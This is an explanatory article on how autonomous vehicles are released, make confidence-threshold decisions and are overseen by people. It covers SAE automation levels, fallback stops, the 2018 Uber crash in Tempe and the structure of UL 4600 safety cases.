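# Safety cases, confidence thresholds and human intervention in autonomous vehicles

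## How a driverless car is allowed to drive, and when it must stop

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle whose own hardware and software do the driving for some or all of a trip. Driving here means steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what appears on it, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others, but not choosing the destination. Engineers call hardware and software that can do all of this on a sustained basis an automated driving system. Robotaxis, taxis with nobody in the driving seat, already carry paying passengers in several cities.

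Three decisions determine how safe a driverless car is. Release is the decision that a particular version of the software may carry people without a driver. The company makes it before the car goes into service, in some countries with a regulator's approval. Action is the choice the driving software continually makes on the road between going, slowing down, stopping and asking for help. Intervention means overruling or halting one car, or a whole fleet, from outside the driving software. It can come from a passenger, a worker in a distant control room, a government agency or a runtime monitor, which is a separate, simpler component that checks the driving software and can override it.

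These decisions affect one another. A company that programs its cars to stop at the least doubt will find it easier to argue that they are fit for release, but it needs more people to get stopped cars moving again, and its cars block more streets. A company that wants its cars to manage with little human help has to prove more before release. Most safety measures in this field reduce the cars' autonomy in this way, though the size of the reduction and who bears its effects vary a good deal.

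### Who must act when the system cannot

Regulators and manufacturers mostly describe automation using terms from SAE International, an engineering society. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, defines six levels: no automation (0), driver assistance (1), partial automation (2), conditional automation (3), high automation (4) and full automation (5). For safety, the main difference between Levels 2, 3 and 4 is who has to act when the system can no longer handle the driving.

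A Level 2 highway feature keeps the car in its lane and at a steady distance from the car ahead. The driver supervises throughout and must notice and deal with hazards whether or not the car gives a warning. A Level 3 feature does all the driving in limited conditions, with a person ready to take over. iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a preview of the international edition of J3016, gives the example of a feature that drives in freeway traffic jams. When it reaches a crash scene it cannot handle, it signals to the person in the driving seat, who takes over and steers around the scene. At Level 4, the vehicle must handle problems itself. In the same edition's example, a vehicle that serves only a fixed area of a city centre has a system failure, turns on its hazard flashers, moves to the shoulder, parks and summons help.

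Levels 3 and 4 can be hard to tell apart because a person may still choose to drive some Level 4 vehicles. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* usefully separates trips on which a person must drive when prompted "in order to maintain safety" from trips on which a person must drive only to reach the destination. A Level 3 car needs a person for safety, whereas someone who takes the wheel of a Level 4 car does so to reach the destination.

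Level 3 is awkward because the person may look away from the road but must stay awake and ready to take over. The vehicle's request to take over is called a transition demand, or a "request to intervene" in SAE's wording. Under the definitions in the iTeh Standards preview, the system must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after making the request. If a radar sensor fails, for instance, the car slows and keeps driving while the person gets ready to take over. Some failures trigger no request. When a tyre bursts, the person has to feel that something is wrong and take over unprompted. Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* also makes the person responsible for deciding whether and how to bring the car to a safe stop.

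Some Level 3 features can pull onto an empty shoulder by themselves. They are still Level 3, because a Level 4 system must be able to reach a safe stop whenever it needs to, and these features rely on a person on roads without a shoulder.

SAE assigns a level to the feature in use, so one car may be at Level 2 on one road and at Level 3 on another. The level is based on what the feature's design requires a person to do, whether or not people actually do it. A driver who neglects the road while using adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature, still counts as the driver.

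### The edge of the domain, and the stop

Every automated driving system below Level 5 has an operational design domain, the conditions its engineers designed it for. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, includes weather, geography, time of day and road features among these conditions. A domain might be the streets of one city, at up to 70 km/h, in any weather short of heavy snow. With a narrower domain, a company has less to prove before release, but the vehicle will reach the domain's limits more often. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of a snowstorm, in which a Level 3 system may alert the driver to resume driving.

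Fallback is the response when a failure, or the vehicle leaving its domain, prevents the system from continuing as planned. A person may take over, or the vehicle may stop itself. If the trip cannot continue, the fallback aims for a minimal risk condition, in which the vehicle is stable and stopped to reduce the chance of a crash. A car that loses its main electrical supply might use a backup battery to reach this condition. If the driving system is too badly damaged to reach it, or if a Level 3 user ignores a transition demand for too long, other parts of the vehicle may bring it to a controlled stop in its lane. SAE calls this a failure mitigation strategy.

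SAE's term "minimal risk condition" overstates how safe the stop has to be. A vehicle can meet the definition by stopping in its current path of travel, which on a fast road may leave it in front of the traffic behind. The United Nations rules of June 2026 use the more modest term "mitigated risk condition", but the problem remains. In April 2026, in a proposal that GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) catalogues, SAE pointed out that the draft UN text did not require manufacturers to report a stop in an unsafe location or define what an unsafe location was.

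Human help can also come from a distance, in two forms. In remote assistance, a person gives advice or confirmation while the vehicle controls its own steering and brakes. In remote driving, the person steers. The European Commission's 2022 text allowed only remote assistance, stating that the remote operator "shall not drive". The operator may tell the vehicle to pull over and stop, or confirm a manoeuvre that the vehicle has proposed while stationary. After such a stop, the operator may also have the vehicle move to a better spot at no more than 6 km/h.

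Network delay is a practical reason to distinguish remote driving from remote assistance. The Commission describes steering and emergency braking as functions that work over milliseconds, and choosing a lane or accepting a gap in traffic as functions that work over seconds. A person connected over a mobile network can plausibly help with the slower functions, but in remote driving any delay in the link delays the steering. A weakness of remote assistance is that the remote person may confirm something the cameras show badly, and the vehicle may then do something it would not have done alone.

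### How much risk may remain

No vehicle is free of risk, so the test for release is whether any unreasonable risk remains, meaning risk that is unacceptable by society's standards. Applying this test requires a comparison, and the result depends on which comparison is used. The European Commission considers risk unreasonable when the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The UN rules require manufacturers to demonstrate that the system poses no unreasonable risk and to keep monitoring it after release (UN News, 2026). The draft of those rules also set the benchmark of a "competent and careful human driver".

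In a hypothetical city, human-driven taxis injure ten people per ten million miles, while careful, sober and attentive drivers would injure six. A robotaxi fleet that injures eight would be safer than the city's taxis but less safe than careful drivers. The careful driver is the stricter benchmark, but it is harder to measure because nobody keeps crash statistics for drivers who are always careful. For this reason, the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) objected that the benchmark is insufficient without objective criteria that manufacturers and regulators can check.

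The public may not accept either. Consumer Reports surveyed 2,130 US adults in December 2024, and 68% wanted stricter safety standards for autonomous vehicles than for ordinary ones, while 3% wanted less strict standards. The question was about standards, not injury rates, so we cannot infer from it how much safer than a human driver a robotaxi would have to be.

Companies increasingly justify release with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. It includes acceptance criteria, which the company sets in advance and the remaining risk must meet. An EU manufacturer must include such criteria in its application for approval and describe the conditions under which the vehicle will send a request to an operator.

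In the United States, more of the regulation happens after release. US statute also uses the term "unreasonable risk", but manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, intervenes mainly through enforcement and defect investigations once the vehicles are on the road. Consumer Reports warned NHTSA that without independent assessment a safety case could become an unreviewed self-attestation. The arrangement lets companies deploy sooner, but it relies on the regulator's power to intervene for much of the protection that prior approval provides in Europe.

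### Two meanings of confidence

Engineers use "confidence" to mean two different things. A confidence score is a number that the software attaches to one perception, prediction or decision, such as 0.97 for "that shape is a cyclist". These scores change many times a second. Assurance confidence is how strongly the people who judge a safety case think the evidence supports a claim, and it changes when somebody produces new evidence.

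On a winter morning, software that reads traffic lights might classify a light as green with a score of 0.99, even though snow covers half of the lens. If the company has tested the software only in summer, its engineers have little reason to believe that it rarely mistakes red for green in snow. Their assurance confidence in that claim is therefore low, despite the high score.

In thick fog the same software might give its reading of a light a score of only 0.40. But if the company has driven it through thousands of foggy junctions, and the score has reliably fallen and the car has stopped whenever the light was unreadable, the engineers can be highly confident that the car will not run a red light in fog, partly because the score is low. A company that offers high scores as evidence of safety is confusing the software's score with the engineers' confidence in the car, unless it can also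 show that the scores are usually right.

### A dark traffic signal

A vehicle has fairly clear reasons to stop when something fails or it reaches the edge of its domain. The decision is harder when nothing has broken and the vehicle is inside its domain, but the software's confidence is low. The European Commission distinguishes hazards caused by malfunctions from those that arise without any fault, such as a missed detection or fog, and requires the absence of unreasonable risk from both. A confidence threshold, the level of certainty below which the vehicle does not act alone, is one way to deal with the second kind.

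Suppose a robotaxi reaches a junction with an unlit traffic signal. In much of the United States drivers must treat such a junction as an all-way stop, so the robotaxi stops. Another car is approaching from the left, and the software has to predict whether its driver will give way. The score for "safe to cross" is 0.93 and the company has set the threshold at 0.95, so the robotaxi waits. The other car slows, the score rises to 0.98, and the robotaxi goes. If the score had stayed low for, say, twenty seconds, the software could have asked a remote assistant for help, and if no answer came, it could have looked for somewhere to park.

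A threshold can lead the car to go when it should wait, or to wait when it should go. Suppose the company collects 1,000 such moments, and crossing was safe in 900 of them and unsafe in 100. The invented counts below show how often each error might occur at three threshold settings.

| Threshold | Goes when it should wait | Waits when it should go |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 18 of 100 | 38 of 900 |
| 0.95 | 8 of 100 | 108 of 900 |
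| 0.99 | 2 of 100 | 302 of 900 |

Raising the threshold reduces wrong crossings but increases needless waits, because it can turn a "go" into a "wait" but never the reverse. Some of the crossings it cancels would have been dangerous and others would have been fine, and the software's scores don't distinguish between them. As the threshold rises, each wrong crossing prevented also adds more needless waits. Going from 0.80 to 0.95 prevents ten wrong crossings and adds 70 needless waits, or seven for each crossing prevented. Going from 0.95 to 0.99 prevents six more and adds 194 waits, or about 32 for each.

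Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does. A wrong crossing may kill someone, although often the other driver will brake in time. A needless wait usually wastes a few seconds, but it can also block an ambulance, tempt the driver behind to overtake rashly, or occupy a remote assistant whom another car needs more. The draft UN rules recognised this harm by requiring automated driving systems to avoid unreasonable disruption to traffic flow, which Consumer Reports noted with approval. To calculate a threshold, engineers must first check that a score of 0.95 means the system is right about 95 times in 100, then decide how much weight to give each error.

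The trade-off holds only while the software and its information stay the same. A better camera, or better training on dark junctions, would raise the scores of safe crossings and lower those of unsafe ones, so the company could reduce both errors at once. The robotaxi can sometimes get a better view by edging forward until it sees past a parked van, though this briefly puts its front closer to the crossing traffic.

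## Uber in Tempe, 2018: suppressed braking and an inattentive safety driver

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own sensors and driving software, and the software was driving. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as the safety driver, whose job was to watch the car and take over when the software made a mistake.

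The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates transport accidents to find their causes and does not assign legal blame. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's own data.

### The last six seconds

The car's radar detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet ahead and the car was travelling at 44 mph. From then on the software relied mostly on lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

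| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
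| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; steering around it is no longer possible; braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's lane; alert sounds and software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Vasquez takes the steering wheel at 39 mph |

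Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software predicted an object's movement from its class and earlier positions. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions. It could not calculate a speed from the one position left, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. When her class stayed the same long enough for the software to track her, it expected her to follow the lane, as a car or cyclist would, and not to cross it.

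Uber's software never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian. Even if it had, the goals it could assign to pedestrians did not include crossing outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber trained its safety drivers to watch for jaywalkers, and several told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

The repeated changes of class were themselves a warning, and a rule that slowed the car whenever an object's class kept changing would have had more than three seconds to work. Uber's software did not slow the car for Herzberg before the emergency. The small drop in speed came from a right turn the software had planned at the next junction.

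### A one-second wait before braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road. It also counted situations in which the deceleration had to build up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency the software withheld braking for one second, in what Uber called action suppression, while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The safety driver could also take over during that second. Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

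This was a reasonable worry. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The investigators did not link those collisions to false alarms, but a car that brakes hard for no visible reason is more likely to be hit from behind.

Action suppression was a threshold for acting based on time instead of a confidence score. A hazard had to persist for a second before the software would respond to it. A longer wait would filter out more false alarms but delay the response to every real emergency. The robotaxi at the dark traffic signal also waited until it was sure enough, but it was standing still, while the Uber car travelled about 60 feet towards Herzberg during its one-second wait. A threshold for acting makes a vehicle more cautious only if its behaviour below the threshold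 is safe.

When the one-second delay ended, the software braked up to its braking limits if that could still prevent the collision. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the software's failure to predict Herzberg's path earlier did more harm than the one-second delay. If the software had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within Uber's limits, the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph because the brakes would have come on gradually. Had Uber allowed the deceleration to build up four times as fast, as it later did, the impact speed would have been in the low 20s, which a pedestrian is much more likely to survive.

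The design relied on the safety driver during the second when the software withheld braking. "The vehicle operator is relied on to intervene and take action," the investigators wrote in their preliminary report, which Fortune (2018) quoted. The software gave no alert when the suppression began, so Vasquez had to notice the danger unaided and could not know that the car was withholding braking. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, whereas UN Regulation 157 later gave drivers ten seconds to take over. Even an alert at the start of the suppression would probably have come too late to prevent the crash. The NTSB calculated that a driver had to brake fully about two seconds before impact to stop short of Herzberg.

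### The Volvo's own brakes

Volvo equipped the XC90 with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians and cyclists. These could have served as a runtime monitor, but they switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and that the brake module had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent one. The year before, Fortune had reported a different reason from Uber, that switching off Volvo's braking would "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". US rules did not require emergency braking on the car, so Uber broke no federal standard by disabling it.

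Volvo later simulated the crash with its warning and automatic braking systems switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before. In 17 of the variations, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

Volvo had an interest in that result, and it modelled the sensors as working perfectly. But Thatcham Research in the UK recreated the crash on a closed course, with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The NTSB concluded only that the factory systems might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

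### What Uber asked of its safety drivers

Uber's safety drivers had to watch the road and the software, keep their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. They also logged unusual events on a tablet. The NTSB describes the system as intended for Level 4, but Vasquez had to supervise it as a Level 2 driver would. The Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* classifies the car as Level 3, but that label does not fit because the software was not built to give her time to take over in an emergency.

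The inward-facing camera showed that Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance began about six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. She told investigators that she had been looking at the tablet, but its data showed no interaction in the last 19 minutes. Streaming service records showed that a television programme had been playing on her account throughout the trip. According to Fox News, her lawyers later claimed in court that she had been looking at a messaging app for Uber employees while the programme played. The camera could not see the phone, so the footage does not show what was on its screen. If the lawyers were right, Uber would bear more of the responsibility, although she was still not watching the road.

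Research that the NTSB reviewed found that people detect failures less reliably when a system seldom fails, a lapse psychologists call automation complacency. Safety drivers are therefore likely to become less attentive as the software improves. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

Uber could have checked on its safety drivers using the cameras in its cars, but supervisors seldom reviewed the recordings, and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, supervisors caught 18 drivers this way breaking the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

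Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had a second employee in the passenger seat to log events. Once the car's tablet made logging easier, Uber gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more test cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people. The second person could also watch the road, and their presence reminded the driver to do the job properly. A driver working alone also had to look away from the road now and then to use the tablet.

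Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also served as safety manager. Uber had a plausible reason for each protection it removed or weakened. It disabled the Volvo's automatic braking because of radar interference, introduced action suppression because of false alarms, and removed the second employee because a simpler tablet let one person do both jobs. But nobody's main job was to work out how much risk these decisions added together. UL 4600, a standard for safety cases published two years after the crash, requires companies to make an explicit argument about overall risk.

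### What Uber changed and what the NTSB recommended

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then it had removed action suppression, after shortening the delay in stages and testing the effect. The software could now brake hard even if this would only reduce the severity of a crash. Uber had switched off Volvo's warning and braking systems because they conflicted with its own. It resolved the conflict by changing its radar frequency and working out with Volvo which system would take priority, so Volvo's systems could stay on.

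The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her. Uber's engineers already knew what had happened in this crash, so the result is weak evidence about how the software would handle a different one.

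Uber put two people back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also set up a separate safety department.

Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it dropped action suppression, but it was testing at 25 mph or less. At 45 mph the software has to react to objects further away, and braking hard for a false alarm is more dangerous. Some of the gain in safety also came from limiting the car to a single mile of slow road.

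The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require companies testing automated vehicles to submit safety self-assessments, and that it evaluate them. These reports were voluntary at the time, and 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California. Arizona had no additional requirements for companies whose test cars had a person inside, so the state, like Uber's software, relied on the safety driver. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive drivers, and have experts review it before granting a permit. It also asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same, and Uber to finish building a formal safety management system.

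### Driver, design or company

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. There is good evidence for this. Streetlights lit the road, nothing blocked her view, and an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. In a test four nights later, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague in similar dark clothes from 637 feet away, though the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for. Uber had banned phone use at the wheel.

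However, the car had little protection against Vasquez's inattention. The simulations suggest that Volvo's own automatic braking or better path prediction would probably have prevented the death even with her looking down. The investigators accepted that briefly suppressing an action might be technically reasonable, but they objected to combining it with a design that withheld emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable, and to the lack of other safeguards. They listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to counter complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to its inadequate safety culture. They also cited Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

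The organisational explanation accounts for the most facts, since Uber's managers decided both how to supervise the drivers and which safeguards to remove. It is also the hardest to test, because engineers can simulate the crash with the brakes switched on, but nobody can test how Uber would have operated in 2017 with a competent safety department.

Uber soon settled with Herzberg's family. In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The offence was an undesignated felony, which the court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. Because she accepted a plea agreement, no jury decided how much attention the law could reasonably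 require from someone watching a car that almost always drove itself correctly.

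## UL 4600: what a safety case has to argue

In July 2019, sixteen months after the Tempe crash, Uber's self-driving unit published a framework for a safety case. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, call the unit the first organisation to use a safety case for self-driving cars. On 1 April 2020 the American standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories (2020) published UL 4600, a voluntary standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It covers what the safety case for such a vehicle has to argue.

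UL 4600 sets out claims that a company has to support and, under each claim, prompts that list points the company should consider. It contains no test scores, pass mark or acceptable level of risk. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* lists four grades of prompt: mandatory, required, highly recommended and recommended. For instance, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), which examined the draft that went to a vote, a company that claims its perception software performs acceptably must report at least the rate at which the software misses objects and the rate at which it detects objects that are not there. The company decides how low each rate has to be. Uber suppressed braking because of false alarms, and this requirement would have made its engineers report missed objects as well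 as false alarms.

UL 4600 defines "safe" as an acceptable level of risk "as defined by the safety case". *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that this lets the company writing the case decide what "safe" means. One company could aim to be as safe as a city's average taxi and another as safe as careful drivers, and both could conform. The standard narrows the choice by applying the test to the vehicle's total risk, and it highly recommends adding up the individual risks.

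The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), extended the standard to trucks and was still the latest in June 2026. It does not cover how well a person supervises the system or takes over from it, as Rafaela Vasquez was employed to do in Tempe. Companies that test with safety drivers have to write that part of the argument themselves. Aurora, a self-driving truck developer that acquired Uber's self-driving unit, did so, as Nat Beuse, Uber's former head of safety, and Lieu explain in *Assurance Through Safety Cases* (2023).

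### Faults, limits and the whole vehicle

Standards from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, partly overlap with UL 4600. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken lidar cable. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any fault, which engineers call the safety of the intended functionality. The Tempe crash falls mostly under ISO 21448 because Uber's car was working as designed.

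*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are insufficient for Levels 3 to 5. It combines UL 4600 with ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification on designing, verifying and validating automated driving systems, which adds risk criteria, validation measures and monitoring after release. A company can do its fault analysis under ISO 26262, its search for unsafe situations under ISO 21448 and its validation under ISO/TS 5083, then use the results as evidence in one UL 4600 safety case, though UL 4600 does not require any of the three. The unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, written by a principal contributor to the standard, calls UL 4600 an "umbrella framework".

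### One branch of a safety case

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and argument. A claim is a statement about the system that may be true or false. Evidence is a test result, analysis or record that bears on a claim. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Most claims are too broad to test directly, so engineers divide them into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it.

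The top claim in Aurora's (2023) framework is that its vehicles "are acceptably safe to operate on public roads". The five claims below it cover normal driving, faults and failures, foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events, the correction of safety problems, and the company's trustworthiness. Aurora published only the top four levels. The full framework has hundreds of claims and thousands of pieces of evidence, according to Aurora's account of a safety case's lifecycle.

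Aurora includes different claims in its safety case for different uses. When a safety driver is on board, the case has to show that Aurora selects, trains and monitors its drivers properly. For driverless trips, Aurora drops those claims and adds one that the vehicle can bring itself to a minimal risk condition after a fault.

A hypothetical robotaxi shows how a company might support that added claim. The car drives on city streets at up to 70 km/h. Its main sensor is a roof lidar, and it also has cameras and radar. The claim is that the car reaches a minimal risk condition when the lidar fails.

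| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle notices the failure within 0.2 seconds | 600 tests in which engineers cut the lidar's power, unplugged its data cable or covered its window | Lidars on the road fail in these ways |
| Cameras and radar can still detect people and vehicles 70 metres ahead | Replays of recorded drives without the lidar data, with rates of missed and false detections | Whatever disables the lidar leaves the cameras and radar working |
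| The vehicle chooses a suitable place to stop and reaches it | 500 trials on a closed course and 50,000 in simulation | Brakes, steering and computer still work, and the road is not icy |
| The stopped vehicle is visible and help arrives soon | Tests of the hazard lights, and records of how quickly crews reach stopped cars | Crews are on duty whenever the cars are |

The argument has to explain how the sub-claims fit together. At 70 km/h the car covers about 4 metres in the 0.2 seconds before it detects the failure. Braking at a moderate 3 metres per second squared takes another 63 metres, for a total of 67, which is why the cameras and radar have to see 70 metres ahead. If the car took a full second to detect the failure, it would need 82 metres, and the replays would no longer be enough. Engineers who relax one sub-claim therefore have to check the others again.

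The third sub-claim depends on what counts as "suitable". Since a stop in a traffic lane can count as a minimal risk condition, the company could easily satisfy the claim by letting the car stop anywhere. An honest company would state when a stop in the lane is acceptable and how often it expects one.

### Two defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or the link between a claim and its evidence. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) distinguishes rebuttals from undercutting challenges. A rebuttal is evidence that a claim is false, while an undercutting challenge shows that the evidence does not support the claim, though the claim may still be true.

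Suppose the lidar on a test car freezes and keeps sending its last image. Because data are still arriving, the car takes four seconds to notice and travels 78 metres in that time. This rebuts the sub-claim that the car notices failures within 0.2 seconds. The engineers can add software that checks whether the image is changing, repeat the tests with frozen images, and keep the cars at lower speeds until they have the results. The new check may mistake a still scene, such as an empty street at a red light, for a frozen image and stop the car needlessly.

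The replays have an undercutting defeater. The engineers deleted the lidar data from drives on which the cameras were clean and working, but a stone or a splash of mud that disables the lidar may also impair the cameras next to it. The cameras and radar may well still see far enough, but the replays are not evidence of that. The company could move some cameras away from the lidar, or test with both out of action and have the car brake in its lane when that happens. Stopping in the lane is a worse outcome, so the company would have to record the remaining risk and justify accepting it.

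The second doubt is more serious when engineers put figures on it. Wagner and Carlan's framework uses quantitative fault trees, diagrams that show how causes combine to produce a hazard and how often engineers expect each cause to occur. Suppose the lidar fails once in 10,000 hours of driving and one in 1,000 of the stops that follow is dangerous. That makes one dangerous stop in 10 million hours. If one lidar failure in ten also blinds the cameras, and every stop after that is dangerous, the rate is about a hundred times higher, at one in 100,000 hours, and making the lidar twice as reliable would only halve it.

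Wagner and Carlan wrote the Open Autonomy Safety Case at the consultancy Edge Case Research as a template for other companies. Their top claim is that the automated driver "is safe enough" for its operational design domain. Three lines of argument support this claim, covering the organisation, the engineering and the operation of the fleet. They included the organisation's safety culture and management because readers need a reason to trust the rest of the case. Edge Case Research published nine levels of the argument but kept its evidence templates private.

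### What "formal" means

When people call a safety case a formal argument, they usually mean only that it has an explicit structure, not that it is a mathematical proof. Engineers often draw this structure in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram with a box for each claim, strategy and piece of evidence. Most safety arguments are inductive, meaning that the evidence makes a claim likely but doesn't guarantee it.

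Machine-checked proof can support parts of a case. Engineers might prove that the robotaxi's software always starts its stopping routine within a tenth of a second of a fault signal. They could not prove that its cameras will detect a pedestrian in a dark coat at 70 metres, because nobody can specify mathematically everything a pedestrian may look like. Computers can also check the logic of a case. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes using an automated reasoning engine to do this. Such a program could find a missing step or a contradiction in the robotaxi's case, but it would not detect flaws in how the evidence was gathered, such as somebody cleaning the cameras before every test.

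### How sure can the assessors be?

Assurance confidence depends on how well the evidence supports the claims and on how hard somebody has looked for reasons to doubt them. Hawkins recommends keeping the argument about risk separate from the argument for trusting the evidence, called the confidence argument, because readers struggle to find the core risk argument in a long document that mixes the two. For the robotaxi, the test results belong in the risk argument, while the reasons for thinking that an unplugged cable resembles a real failure belong in the confidence argument.

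Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) makes the search for defeaters systematic. Under this framework, an argument's steps should preferably be deductive, meaning that the sub-claims, if true, guarantee the claim above them. The robotaxi's branch is not deductive, because all four sub-claims could be true and a van could still run into the back of the car while it was braking. The engineers would have to add a sub-claim about the traffic behind.

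Under Assurance 2.0, people may accept a safety case once they are satisfied that no remaining doubt would change their decision. They have to answer each defeater, reduce the risk it exposes, or accept it as a recorded residual doubt. This still leaves a lot to judgement. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to arguments about the misuse of AI models, notes that practitioners have to set their own thresholds for sufficient confidence.

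Some researchers have tried to replace this judgement with a calculation, in which an assessor gives each piece of evidence a number for confidence and a formula combines the numbers into one for the top claim. Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed twelve such techniques for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Five used Bayesian networks, which calculate probabilities through a chain of dependent variables. Six used theories that separate disbelief from uncertainty, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the published examples where they could, then varied them to see whether the formulas still gave sensible answers. They found cases where the answers were not sensible for nine of the twelve techniques. Most proponents had offered only a worked example with a plausible result.

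The robotaxi's branch shows why it is hard to choose a formula for combining confidence in sub-claims. Suppose an assessor has 95% confidence in three of the sub-claims but only 10% in the one about noticing the failure. A simple average gives 74%, which is absurdly high because a car that does not notice the failure will not stop for it. Multiplying gives a more sensible 9%, but it treats doubts as independent and gives a lower result when the argument is more detailed. If engineers divided the same argument into twenty sub-claims and the assessor had 95% confidence in each, the product would be 36%, even though the car would be no less safe.

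Graydon and Holloway concluded that the techniques needed more validation before anyone used them to decide whether to put a critical system into service. Their review predates much of the work on driverless cars, and nine counterexamples do not rule out a better formula, but those who propose one still have to show that it works. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) treats the calculation of confidence as a research topic and accepts that in many situations assessors will judge a claim "adequate" without calculating a number. Numbers remain useful at lower levels of the safety case, for things engineers can count, such as missed detections.

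### A case written to persuade

The most serious criticism is that a safety case starts from its conclusion. Because of confirmation bias, a team that has to show that a car is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this argument against requiring safety cases. *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, adds that reviewers have the same bias and argues for prescriptive rules based on past accidents instead.

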